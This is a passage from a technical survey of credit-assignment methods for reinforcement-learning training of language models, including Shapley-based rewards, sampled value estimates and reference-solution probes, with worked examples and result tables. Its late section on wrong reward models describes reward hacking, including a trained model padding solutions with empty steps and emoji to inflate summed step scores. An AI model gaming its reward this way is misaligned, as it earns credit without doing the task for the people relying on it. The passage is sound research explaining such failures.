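Unlike attention weights, the shares can have different signs. They also add up to the score of the full review, because the intermediate scores cancel within each order. In general, the sum is $v(P)-v(\varnothing)$, a property game theorists call efficiency. If the empty text scores zero, this is the same as return-equivalence, which requires the shares to add up to the total.

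The row with the plot first adds the segments in the order they were written and gives the same split as *RED*. The other row adds the plot segment after the acting segment, so the plot segment's share depends on text that comes after it.

### SCAR

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values as rewards in RLHF. It scores a subset of the parts of a response by leaving them in their original positions and filling the gaps with blank spaces. Each part's Shapley value goes to its last token. A parameter sets how much of the reward comes from these values, and the rest is given at the end of the response.

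Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the parts, which means more than a million scores for 20 parts. For longer responses, Cao and colleagues reduce the number of parts by treating each phrase or sentence as one part. They also use an approximation called the Owen value, which arranges the parts in nested groups. To value a part, they try different combinations within its own group but include or leave out every other group as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of parts. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as the parts and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, though each was run only once.

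The main experiments used tasks similar to those in the ABC paper and five random seeds. The table gives the average reward-model score on test prompts.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

AI judges also preferred SCAR, but by less than one might expect from the scores. For summaries, it won 61.2 per cent of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and 60.3 per cent with ABC. For instructions, it won 56.3 and 54.9 per cent. Dividing the score equally did worse than leaving it undivided on instructions, although it had done better on the similar task in the ABC paper. The ABC paper's figures are averages over all of training, while the figures here are for the final policy, so equal shares may speed up learning without improving the final result.

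SCAR depends on the reward model giving sensible scores to texts with gaps. These texts resemble the model's training data even less than the unfinished responses in Nikulkov's tests do. Cao and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and say their method may not suit programs that check only a final answer.

The proof that SCAR preserves optimal policies refers to potential-based shaping but doesn't construct a potential. It shows directly that total rewards stay the same, which is enough, even with a KL penalty. But as with ABC, PPO can still move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the first half of a response scores 1 on its own, and the model chooses between two endings. Ending C makes sense only after the first half, so it scores 0 alone and 5 with the first half. Ending D is a stock phrase that scores 3 alone and 4 with the first half.

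The Shapley value is 2 for C and 3 for D, so an update based on later rewards favours the stock phrase and the worse response. For film reviews and instructions, SCAR takes 80 per cent of the reward from Shapley values. That setting would give 2.6 and 3.2, which is still the wrong order. *RED*'s rule gives 4 and 3, which is the right order, because it compares the endings only when the first half is present.

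### Attribution and credit

An attribution describes how a score came about, while credit, in the sense of the advantage, compares an action with what the policy would otherwise have done. A sentence can raise the score by 2 compared with a blank, but if the sentences the model usually writes there raise it by 3, the model should write that sentence less often. A phrase that the model always writes can have a large share of the score but an advantage of zero.

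With a critic, the blank-space comparison matters less because PPO compares each token's rewards with the average for that prefix. But the critic cannot restore credit that the attribution has assigned to earlier tokens.

Attention is an even less direct measure of credit, because it does not measure how the score would change if a token were missing. In an example from the SCAR paper, ABC gives a large part of the reward to the final full stop of a film review, although training the policy to write more full stops would not improve its reviews. By the last layer, the full stop's representation can contain information about the whole sentence, so the reward model may use it to assess the sentence's quality.

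Shapley values for single tokens can be hard to interpret too. The same review begins "initially disturbing to sit through", and SCAR gives −0.5 to "disturbing" but −1.8 to "sit". The negative impression comes from the whole phrase, and the method does not ensure that most of the penalty goes to the word a writer would change.

### Comparing actions with the policy's own alternatives

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) brings attribution closer to credit by replacing actions with other actions instead of blanks. After an episode with return $Y$, the method selects some of the episode's steps and replays the episode with new actions at those steps. The new actions come from a baseline policy, which during training is the agent's current policy.

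As long as the replay is in the same state and takes the same action as the original episode, it reuses the original outcome, including any luck. Once the two diverge, the environment produces new outcomes, and the current policy chooses the actions. If the replay returns $Y'$, the selected steps contributed $Y-Y'$. The share of the action at step $t$ is its Shapley value, $\phi_t$, computed from these contributions.

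The shares add up to $Y$ minus the return of a replay in which every action is new. The totals therefore differ from the original returns, and the paper needs another argument for keeping the optimal policies. Li and colleagues (a different Li from the first author of *RED*) claim that each action's own share is enough to produce the original policy gradient in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\phi_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[Y\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

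This works in the earlier example of a choice between A, which returns 1, and B, which returns 0.8. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, the average share is $0.2(1-p)$ for A and $-0.2p$ for B. These shares differ by 0.2, the same as the returns, and the later actions, which have no effect, get zero.

With two decisions that depend on each other, the claim fails. In the key-and-door problem, suppose the agent chooses at random. Averaged over the coin and the replays, the shares are:

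| Episode | Return | Share of the first choice | Share of the door choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door open | 10 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Key, door shut | 0 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| No key | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

For the first choice, the shares average 2.5 with the key and −2.5 without it, which gives the correct difference of 5. At the door, opening it is worth 10 more than leaving it shut, but the shares differ by only 7.5. The other 2.5 appears in the share of the first choice, which is 3.75 if the agent later opens the door and 1.25 if it doesn't. The gradient for the door choice is therefore 75 per cent of what it should be. In general, the correct gradient is multiplied by $(1+p)/2$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the key.

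The published proof instead shows that the gradient stays the same if the agent multiplies the sum of all the shares by the sum of all the gradient terms. That would give every action in an episode the same weight, losing the separate credit that the method is meant to provide. In the key-and-door problem, the error changes the size of the update but not its direction. But if one network chooses the actions in many states, scaling some of its updates can change the direction of the overall update.

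The argument also requires the baseline policy to stay fixed during each update. If the baseline always equals the current policy, the expected sum of the shares is zero for every policy, so maximising it favours none of them. Policy-gradient methods meet this requirement because they treat rewards as constants when computing an update.

The method also assumes that the random outcomes of different state-action pairs are independent. In the key-and-door problem, the replay therefore flips a new coin whenever the first choice changes, although the choice has no influence on the coin. When the original coin adds 2 to the return, the first choice's share then rises by 1 on average, so the method removes only part of the luck from that share.

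Each step's share also depends on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues examined an optimal 13-step path through a grid world with a key, a door and a goal. With random actions as the baseline, the steps received nearly equal shares. With a baseline that follows the shortest route but ignores walls, the steps after the door received about zero, because the baseline would have taken them anyway.

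They also trained agents with φ-PPO, which uses the shares as rewards in PPO and replays episodes with large shares more often. In one test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and every reward contained noise with a standard deviation of 10. φ-PPO learned the optimal policy in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58 per cent for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and about 5 per cent for ordinary PPO. φ-PPO used one replay per episode, which doubled the number of environment steps.

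In a second test, the agent had to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row while shortcuts offered smaller immediate rewards. φ-PPO was the only method that still worked well on chains longer than 10 steps. But it needed 16 replays per episode, and Li and colleagues say that it was not the best method when they counted all simulated steps. In a third test, which had no noise, several earlier methods did as well or better.

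All these training problems are small, and the method needs a simulator that can restart from any state. A language model without tools can do this because it can continue from any prefix. But once a replay changes a token, every later prefix is different, so the replay can never return to the original text. The method would then have to generate new continuations from a response's prefixes and compare them with the response.

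## Redistribution for reasoning models with checkable answers

For many mathematics and programming problems, a program called a verifier can check the final answer, so developers don't need a reward model. A correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. This reward is more reliable than a learned score, but it comes only after the model gives an answer. A single number must therefore guide the training of a whole chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which can be thousands of tokens long.

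As described earlier, GRPO's uniform advantage penalises the sound reasoning in a wrong answer. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbePO* that when a correct solution takes a wrong turn and later recovers, GRPO also reinforces the wrong turn as much as the recovery.

Giving every token the same credit is noisy but, without clipping, unbiased, so a finer division helps only if it removes more noise than it adds error. In principle, each token's credit should equal the change it causes in the probability of a correct answer. The methods below estimate that change in different ways.

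### Measuring progress with extra continuations

The most direct way to estimate a partial solution's chance of success is to have the current model finish it several times and count the correct answers. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), does this at every boundary between reasoning steps. It then gives each token in a step the change in estimated success over that step.

Giving every token in a step the whole change in estimated success over that step is correct on average, because the expected success at the end of the step, given a particular token, is the value of having written that token. The success estimate at the start of the step acts as a baseline.

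However, the estimates are noisy. VinePPO samples nine continuations at each boundary. If the success probability is one half, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.17, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.24. A step that raises the probability by 0.1 will therefore often appear to lower it.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues ran VinePPO on DeepSeekMath-7B, a model for mathematics, with 512 responses per update. VinePPO generated an average of 27,265 continuations per update, or 53 per response, even though responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. Training took 944 GPU-hours.

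Long chains of thought increase the compute needed to estimate values by sampling continuations. *RREDCoT* reports that estimating values for 30 competition problems, with at most 40 segments per solution, took 100 GPU-hours. Cutting continuations off early would save time but bias the estimates, because it would discard many that eventually reach the correct answer.

Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), by Guo and colleagues (2025), uses longer segments. It places boundaries at fixed intervals or at tokens the model gave a low probability. One version, SPO-tree, generates the continuations as a branching tree and uses them for training as well as measurement.

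### A few probes per problem

Hu and colleagues' method, ProbePO, reduces the computation by measuring at only a few places. It generates eight responses to each problem, chooses at most five boundaries across the whole group, and samples eight continuations from each boundary, for a total of at most 40. At least three of the eight responses therefore contain no chosen boundary and receive ordinary GRPO credit.

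A probe is most useful where the next choice strongly affects the chance of success. Measuring that effect directly would require more continuations, so ProbePO instead uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. It ranks boundaries by the highest entropy among the eight successive predictions starting at each one.

Entropy is a weak guide to which choices matter, because it can be high when a model is choosing between two synonyms that lead to the same answer. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between entropy and the estimated importance of the next choice was about 0.27. Even so, the boundary ranked highest by entropy captured more of the variation in expected success than a random one, by 18 percentage points on one set and 11 on the other.

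To reduce noise, ProbePO moves each estimate towards the group's average reward $\mu$. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $M$ continuations succeed, the estimate becomes

$$\hat V=\frac{M\hat p+n_0\mu}{M+n_0}$$

with $M=8$ and $n_0=4$. The raw result therefore gets two-thirds of the weight.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so $\mu=0.25$. One wrong response is 4,000 tokens long and is probed once, after 3,000 tokens. Five of eight continuations from that point succeed, so the estimated chance of success there is $(5+1)/12=0.5$. The first segment raises the estimate by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, and the second lowers it by 0.5, to 0, because the final answer is wrong. Dividing these changes by the group's standard deviation of 0.43 gives +0.58 for the first segment and −1.15 for the second.

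ProbePO subtracts the average of these values over all tokens, 0.14, from each one and adds the result to the GRPO advantage of −0.58. Tokens in the first segment receive an advantage of −0.14, and those in the second receive −1.88. The average over the response is still −0.58.

The first segment still gets a small penalty, although it improved the chance of success, because ProbePO keeps the original GRPO advantage and its noise. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model correctly derived that a length was 10, then confused two ratios and answered 5. The final segment received −2.89, but the segment with the correct derivation still received −1.08.

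Hu and colleagues point out that the update can change even when the average advantage stays the same, because different tokens have different gradients. If the value estimates are exact, there is no shrinkage, and the segment lengths don't depend on the model's choices, a short calculation shows that the expected gradient for each segment points in the right direction. Its size is that of the GRPO gradient multiplied by 2 minus the segment's share of the tokens, so a segment with 10 per cent of the tokens gets an expected update 1.9 times as large as under GRPO. Some of ProbePO's benefit could come from these larger updates, and a GRPO run with a higher learning rate would help test this.

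A probe changes the update even if its estimate carries no information. If shrinkage moved the estimate in the example all the way to the group average of 0.25, the two segments would receive −0.43 and −1.01. The whole difference between that average and the actual result would fall in the last segment.

### How ProbePO compares with uniform credit

Hu and colleagues trained three models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with each set weighted equally. TreePO is another method that branches its responses into a tree.

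| Method | DeepSeekMath-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.62 | 46.49 | 38.26 |
| SPO-tree | 15.34 | 46.01 | 38.43 |
| TreePO | 16.58 | 46.97 | 39.04 |
| VinePPO | 17.31 | not tested | not tested |
| ProbePO | 19.34 | 48.37 | 41.11 |

On DeepSeekMath-7B, all three earlier methods with finer credit did worse than GRPO. SPO-tree also did worse than GRPO on the second model and only slightly better on the third. Hu and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their own method, so the earlier methods may not have had their best settings. Still, the results show that finer credit doesn't always improve training.

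ProbePO scored higher than GRPO in all 18 comparisons, each of which tested one model on one test set. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only three pairs of trained models. The paper also doesn't report how much the scores vary across repeated training runs. Some differences involve few correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeekMath-7B got 28 of 960 answers right with ProbePO (2.92 per cent) and 17 with GRPO (1.77 per cent).

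ProbePO generates extra text at every step, so the comparison at equal training time is more informative. After about 11 hours on the same hardware, Qwen3-4B scored 80.0 per cent with ProbePO and 75.5 per cent with GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Over all six sets, the difference was 1.95 points. On DeepSeekMath-7B, ProbePO took 231 GPU-hours, about a quarter of VinePPO's time.

In another test on Qwen3-4B, replacing the chosen boundaries with random positions lowered average accuracy from 41.4 to 40.1 per cent. Removing the shrinkage had almost the same effect. Both results support the design, but two runs of the same method could also differ by about one point.

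### RREDCoT: using a known solution

Many training problems come with a worked solution as well as an answer. RREDCoT, by Ielanskyi, Hochreiter and colleagues, uses both to estimate progress without generating extra text. Hochreiter is also an author of the RUDDER paper, and the new method replaces RUDDER's LSTM with the language model itself. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete chain of thought.
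2. The method splits the text at line breaks or other keywords. It then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains.
3. After each segment, it computes the probability that the model would give the reference answer, and the probability that it would write the reference solution.
4. It adds the changes in these two probabilities to get the segment's credit.
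5. It normalises the credits and multiplies each token's GRPO gradient by the result.

The segmentation combines keywords and entropy because each has weaknesses on its own. Keywords reflect how people divide text, which may not match the places where the model's reasoning could change. Entropy can pick places where the model is only choosing between synonyms.

Step 3 uses two probabilities because the model can either answer immediately or keep thinking. The probability of the reference answer measures how well the model would do if it stopped, and the probability of the reference solution is a proxy for how well it could still do if it continued. Computing both takes much less time than sampling, because the model scores existing text instead of generating new text.

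These probabilities can vary greatly in size. If the model gives each token of a 300-token solution a probability of 0.7, the whole solution has a probability below $10^{-46}$, and changes in it would be negligible beside changes in the probability of a short answer. In one experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues used changes in log probability, which avoids this problem but alters what the credit measures. A rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent then counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent, although the second improves the chance of success far more.

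### What one reference solution misses

The true value of a prefix depends on every correct solution the model might still write. RREDCoT counts only the reference solutions, so it underestimates the value. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that changes in its estimate can still be informative, because a segment that makes a reference solution more or less likely tends to do the same to similar solutions.

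This argument fails when a problem has several quite different solutions. Suppose a geometry problem can be solved by construction or by algebra. Before a segment, the model has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by each route, for a total of 60 per cent. In the segment, the model commits to algebra, which raises its total chance of success to 90 per cent. If the reference solution uses the construction, the chance of success by that route falls from 30 per cent to zero. An estimate based on that route would therefore be a drop of 30 points, even though the total chance of success rose by 30.

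Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be meaningless in such cases, but they expect these cases to be rare in mathematics. The probability of the reference answer can partly correct the error, because both routes lead to the same answer.

They tested their estimates on one solution to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. For comparison, they generated 20 continuations after each segment. This took about 80 GPU-hours, while computing the RREDCoT credits took about 0.3 GPU-hours. They also computed two attributions, one using gradients and another, called leave-one-out, that measured how strongly each segment affected the probability of the later text.

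The two attributions agreed closely with each other, while RREDCoT agreed best with the sampled values, especially late in the solutions. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that attribution alone is unsuitable for credit assignment. But the comparison favours RREDCoT, because only it had access to the correct answer. The comparison shows that a method needs information about success, but it doesn't test how well attributing the answer's probability would work.

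The sampled values are also noisy. With 20 continuations, an estimate near one half has a standard error of 0.11, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.16. This noise lowers the measured correlation for every method.

### RREDCoT in training

Ielanskyi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps with GRPO and with RREDCoT, allowing up to 25,000 tokens per response. They tested both models on three years of the AIME, which has 30 questions a year, and each model answered every question eight times. The last column converts the differences into numbers of correct answers.

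| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT | Difference, out of 240 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.908 | +14 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.583 | −4 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.267 | 0.442 | 0.475 | +8 |

Over all three years, RREDCoT gave 18 more correct answers out of 720, an improvement of 2.5 percentage points. The eight answers to each question are not independent, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of questions than on the number of answers. If the change in accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error over 90 questions would be about 2 points. The observed difference could then easily be due to chance, even without any variation between training runs. On two other sets of mathematics problems, RREDCoT was ahead by about 2 points.

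GRPO also used twice RREDCoT's learning rate because it did worse at the lower one. RREDCoT needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO, but the paper does not compare the methods at equal computation. With RREDCoT's computation budget, GRPO could have trained for 750 to 1,000 steps.

A smaller experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared the best of two RREDCoT checkpoints with the best of three from an earlier GRPO project. RREDCoT scored higher on three of five tests and lower on the other two. Its largest gain, from 0.725 to 0.800 on AMC23, corresponds to three of the test's 40 questions.

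### Weights that add up to one

RREDCoT multiplies each token's gradient by a weight. Citing RUDDER's theorem, Ielanskyi and colleagues state that this leaves the training objective unbiased as long as the weights in each response add up to one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this for an agent that uses only each step's own share of the return, as the example of A and B showed. GRPO subtracts the group average before applying the weights, which solves the problem in that example but not in general.

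Suppose a model starts half of its solutions with method X, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and half with method Y, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.65, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.35 and a wrong one has −0.65, before any division by the standard deviation. With uniform credit, the choice of X gets an average advantage of −0.05 and the choice of Y gets +0.05, so the model learns to choose Y more often.

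Now suppose that when X succeeds, the method gives the choice of X twice the average weight. When X fails, it blames a later slip and gives the choice half the average weight. The choice of Y always has average weight, and the other tokens' weights adjust so that each response has the same total. The average credit for choosing X is now

$$0.6\times0.35\times2-0.4\times0.65\times0.5=+0.29$$

while choosing Y still receives +0.05. The model therefore learns to prefer the worse method.

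The optimal redistribution would give the choice of X a credit of −0.05 whether or not the solution succeeds. In a successful solution, this requires a negative weight, because positive weights give every token in a response credit of the same sign. Weighting is therefore safe only to the extent that the weighted credits approximate the optimal ones.

The claim about sums also fails for response length. The original GRPO divides each response's update by the number of tokens in the response, so the weights add up to one. Dividing by a fixed maximum length instead only changes the size of the update, although Ielanskyi and colleagues say it changes the optimal policy. Dividing by each response's own length can cause exactly the error in the example, if X's correct solutions are half as long as Y's solutions and X's wrong solutions are twice as long.

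The normalisation in the Qwen3-4B experiment also causes a problem. In the earlier example of a failed solution, the sound reasoning changed the probability of success by +0.35, the algebra mistake by −0.5 and the remaining tokens by −0.1, for a total of −0.25. Dividing each change by this total gives weights of −1.4, 2 and 0.4. Multiplying these weights by the GRPO advantage of −0.58 gives credits of +0.81, −1.15 and −0.23, which have the right signs.

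The experiment instead divided by the sum of the absolute values, here 0.95. That gives weights of 0.37, −0.53 and −0.11, which don't add up to one. Multiplying them by −0.58 gives credits of −0.21, +0.30 and +0.06. If the program follows the published formula, it penalises the sound reasoning and rewards the mistake. The signs are usually right for correct answers, because the probability of the reference answer tends to rise over the whole solution.

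The smaller experiment avoided this problem by using positive weights and measuring progress towards the model's own answer instead of the reference answer. In a failed solution, the largest penalty therefore falls on the segments that contributed most to the wrong answer. Using the changes in success directly as advantages, as VinePPO does, would avoid the normalisation.

### Several rewards in one response

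Some tasks have several verifiers. For example, a program that turns questions into database queries can receive one reward for the right format, another for a query that runs, and a third for the correct result. A method called GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, but every token still gets the same total. If the query is correct but a required tag is missing, the penalty for the missing tag also applies to the query's tokens.

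*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, which gives more of each reward's advantage to the tokens that the reward depends on. After the model writes a response, MRTPO has the model read it twice. The first time, the prompt includes the information used by all the verifiers, such as the required format, the database's error message and the reference query. The second time, the prompt leaves out the information for one reward. If this changes the model's prediction at a token, MRTPO treats that token as relevant to that reward.

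Let $q_t$ measure the difference between the two predictions at token $t$, and let $\bar q$ be its average over the response. The token's weight is

$$w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

With the usual setting of $\beta=0.5$, a token with five times the average relevance gets a weight of 3, and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. The weights average one over the response, so they leave each reward's average advantage unchanged. As with RREDCoT, the gradient may still be biased, because the weights can depend on how the response ended.

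Zhai and colleagues provide stronger evidence than most because they repeated the training with different random seeds. For database queries with a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 71.55 per cent (standard deviation 0.27) with GDPO to 73.15 per cent (standard deviation 0.19) with MRTPO. When they shuffled the weights within each response, accuracy fell to 71.03 per cent, so uneven credit helped only when the right tokens received more of it.

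The gains were smaller on other tasks. On prompts with many separate instructions, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for one model and 0.7 for another. For calls to software tools, the final results were close to GDPO's, but the model learned the required format much sooner. After ten training steps, the smaller model used it in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent when trained with GDPO. Each training step took 10 to 20 per cent longer.

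Zhai and colleagues say that the benefit grows with the number of rewards. Their averages don't support this, because the gains were smaller on prompts with 5 to 13 rewards than on database queries with three. The claim rests mainly on one test of instructions absent from training, where the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points.

*MEMCALIB* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to train models to use stored facts about a user. The method removes a fact from the prompt and measures how the probability of each token in the finished response changes. If the model relied too much on the fact, the method assigns the penalty to the tokens that the fact made more likely.

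Assigning credit is harder when the model should have used a fact but didn't, because there is no text to penalise. In this case, Cao and colleagues penalise the tokens the model wrote even though the fact made them less likely. They report that their method gave the best overall results with all three models they trained. In their experiments, uniform credit tended to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

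### When uniform credit does as well

Some methods avoid both extra continuations and reference solutions by using signals the model already produces. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) compared several of these with uniform credit by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with LoRA, which keeps the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters.

One method weighted tokens by how improbable they were, another by how much they reduced the model's uncertainty, and a third by how far their probability had moved from the original model's. ARCA weighted them by how much the added parameters changed the model's internal representation. The table shows accuracy on 200 test problems when the model always chose the most likely token, and how often at least one of four sampled answers was correct.

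| Basis of the weights | Accuracy | At least one of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.620 | 0.675 |
| Improbable tokens | 0.520 | 0.650 |
| Reduced uncertainty | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Distance from original model | 0.565 | 0.670 |
| ARCA | 0.590 | 0.680 |

Uniform credit had the highest accuracy. With 200 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and each method had only one training run. Most of the differences could therefore be due to chance, although the 10-point loss from favouring improbable tokens is less likely to be.

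Lafuente-Mercado suggests that LoRA makes the first three signals unreliable. The weights from these signals were as concentrated as if the credit had been spread evenly over only 5 to 7 per cent of the tokens. But he did not train a full model for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment whether LoRA was the cause. The weights could also be this concentrated because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict.

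A simpler explanation is that none of these signals measures progress towards the correct answer. An improbable token gets the same weight whether it is a clever idea or a mistake.

### From tokens to turns

When a model uses tools, each action is a whole turn, so credit has to be assigned both to turns and to the tokens within them. Of the 56 core credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey, 31 address tool-using agents, with or without reasoning tasks, and 21 address reasoning alone.

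Extra continuations require much more computation here. In the software-repair set-up described earlier, a task took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Continuing once from every turn would take about 32 times as many tokens as the original attempt, because each continuation covers half of the task on average. With eight continuations per turn, measuring one attempt would take about 33 million tokens.

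The environment also has to return to the same state each time. If the agent has deleted a file, giving the agent the old text again does not restore the file. A website may also have changed since the first attempt. Zhang therefore distinguishes repeating the conversation from restoring the environment.

Zhang shows that a fair comparison is possible if the environment can be restored fully. From the same state, one run takes the agent's original action and another takes an alternative. Both then continue under the same policy and conditions. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the original action's effect relative to that alternative. Both runs start after any earlier lucky search result, so the action gets no credit for it.

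Without restoration, the records may not show whether an action helped. Suppose a hidden server setting determined which of two tools an agent used, and every recorded attempt succeeded. Tool A might work under both settings and tool B under only one, or the reverse. The records would be the same either way, so no method could use them to determine which tool was better.

Restoring an exact state is difficult even when the environment doesn't change. Zhang cites Matteson (2026), which found that feeding a prefix back into a model can add noise to estimates of token credit because it doesn't exactly restore the original computation's state. Zhang recommends measuring this noise by repeating runs that should be identical. He read 42 of the methods closely and found that 19 explicitly addressed the difficulty of replaying an attempt and 10 addressed information hidden from the agent.

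## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Most of the methods described so far rely on a learned model, which can be wrong in two ways. It can give a poor response a high total score, which redistribution can't correct. It can also get the total right but credit the wrong steps, and redistribution itself can introduce this error.

### A wrong score

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any response that ends with an offer of further help, even if the offer is useless. A redistribution that preserves totals keeps this 0.5. The theorem that such a redistribution preserves optimal policies holds even when the score is wrong, so the best policy under the wrong score is still the best after redistribution, and it makes the offer every time.

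Redistribution may also cause the model to learn this habit sooner. Suppose the rest of the response makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 2. A learner given only whole scores needs about 800 responses with the offer and 800 without it to measure the offer's effect with a standard error of 0.1. With an accurate division, the offer gets a reward of 0.5 in every response, so one response of each kind is enough. Better credit assignment speeds up learning of whatever the score favours, whether or not it helps the user.

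### A wrong division

If the shares still add up to the right total, a wrong division mainly slows learning by making the updates noisier. The expected update stays correct as long as the division is causal and the learner adds up all later rewards without a discount.

When each token's reward is the difference between successive prefix scores, a bad prefix score acts as a bad baseline. Suppose final scores vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 1. If the prefix score is off by 3, the mean square of the next token's weight rises from 1 to 10, and the learner needs roughly ten times as many responses for an equally precise update.

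Errors of this size are plausible because ordinary prefix scores are unreliable. Nikulkov measured the mean squared difference between prefix scores and the final score of the same response. It was 13.62 for an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.22 for the version he trained to score prefixes. Part of this gap may come from a difference in scale between the two models' scores.

Developers can also limit how far credit departs from an equal split. In MRTPO, Zhai and colleagues start the share of the advantage assigned by relevance at zero and raise it gradually during training. When several rewards concentrate on the same tokens, MRTPO also caps the amount added to or taken from each token at the size of its uniform advantage, so a token's advantage can at most double.

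### How much a wrong total can cost

If the shares do not add up to the right total, the learner maximises a different objective. A short derivation limits the damage. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true return of episode $\tau$ and $\hat G(\tau)$ the total of its proxy rewards, and suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every possible episode. The expected proxy return $\hat J(\pi)$ of any policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of its true expected return $J(\pi)$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the proxy,

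$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The first and last inequalities use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest proxy return. So $\hat\pi$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$. A KL penalty subtracts the same amount from both objectives for a given policy, so the bound also holds for the penalised return.

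In the earlier example of four returns that no sum could fit, every prediction was off by 6, so the bound on the loss is 12. The proxy gives its highest total, 6, to the pair of choices (0, 1), which has a true return of 0. The best pair, (1, 1), has a true return of 10 but a proxy total of only 4. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses 10. This is 2 less than the bound because the proxy scores the wrong pair 2 points above the best one.

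A constant error does no harm, so only the spread of the errors matters. If all the errors lie between $a$ and $b$, the loss is at most $b-a$. *RED* can therefore leave out the bare prompt's score without any loss, however large that score is.

Errors in single steps add up. If a proxy overrates each token by 0.01, the total for a 3,000-token response is 30 too high. The error grows with response length, so the policy can increase its proxy return by writing more.

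### Why a small average error is not enough

The bound requires a small error in every episode the policy might produce, but training and testing a reward model only measure the average error over episodes already collected.

Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model overrate it by 5, and all other scores are correct and equal. The average error is 0.0005. If we then train the policy on this score with a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an overrated response by $e^{5/0.5}$, or about 22,000, so these responses make up 69 per cent of its output. The average error rises to 3.4, although the reward model hasn't changed.

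The reward model's average error can grow by a factor as large as the largest ratio between a response's new and old probabilities. For text, a response's ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If training raises the probability of each of 1,000 tokens by 1 per cent, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of about 21,000. A policy can therefore change very little at each token and still concentrate on responses that were too rare to affect the reward model's test results.

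### Adding up the scores of steps

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward. Step-by-step rewards have produced many examples. The simplest way to train on a process reward model's scores is to add them to the reward for a correct answer, but the total then grows with the number of steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. When they added a reward model's scores to the reward for correct answers, the language model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 24.9 to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training problems. With the reward for correct answers alone, it rose to 30.6 per cent.

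In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 but contained no mathematics. It then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. The reward model gave these low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the examples shown, but the solution's total reward was still 146.42. In the paper's main settings, a correct answer added 5 to the reward, so 25 meaningless steps at 0.2 each would add the same amount.

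The reward model did score the emoji as poor steps. The larger mistake was adding up its scores, because a score for whether a step is correct does not measure that step's share of the return. When the scores are added up, a policy can raise its total by repeating any step that earns a positive score.

Simple corrections did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues tried dividing the rewards by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step. In tests with artificially altered solutions, a solution that repeated its last sentence many times could still score higher than the original under either correction. Standardising the step scores only delayed the collapse, and accuracy fell from 29.7 per cent after two passes through the data to 12.4 per cent after five.

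### The clip and delta rules

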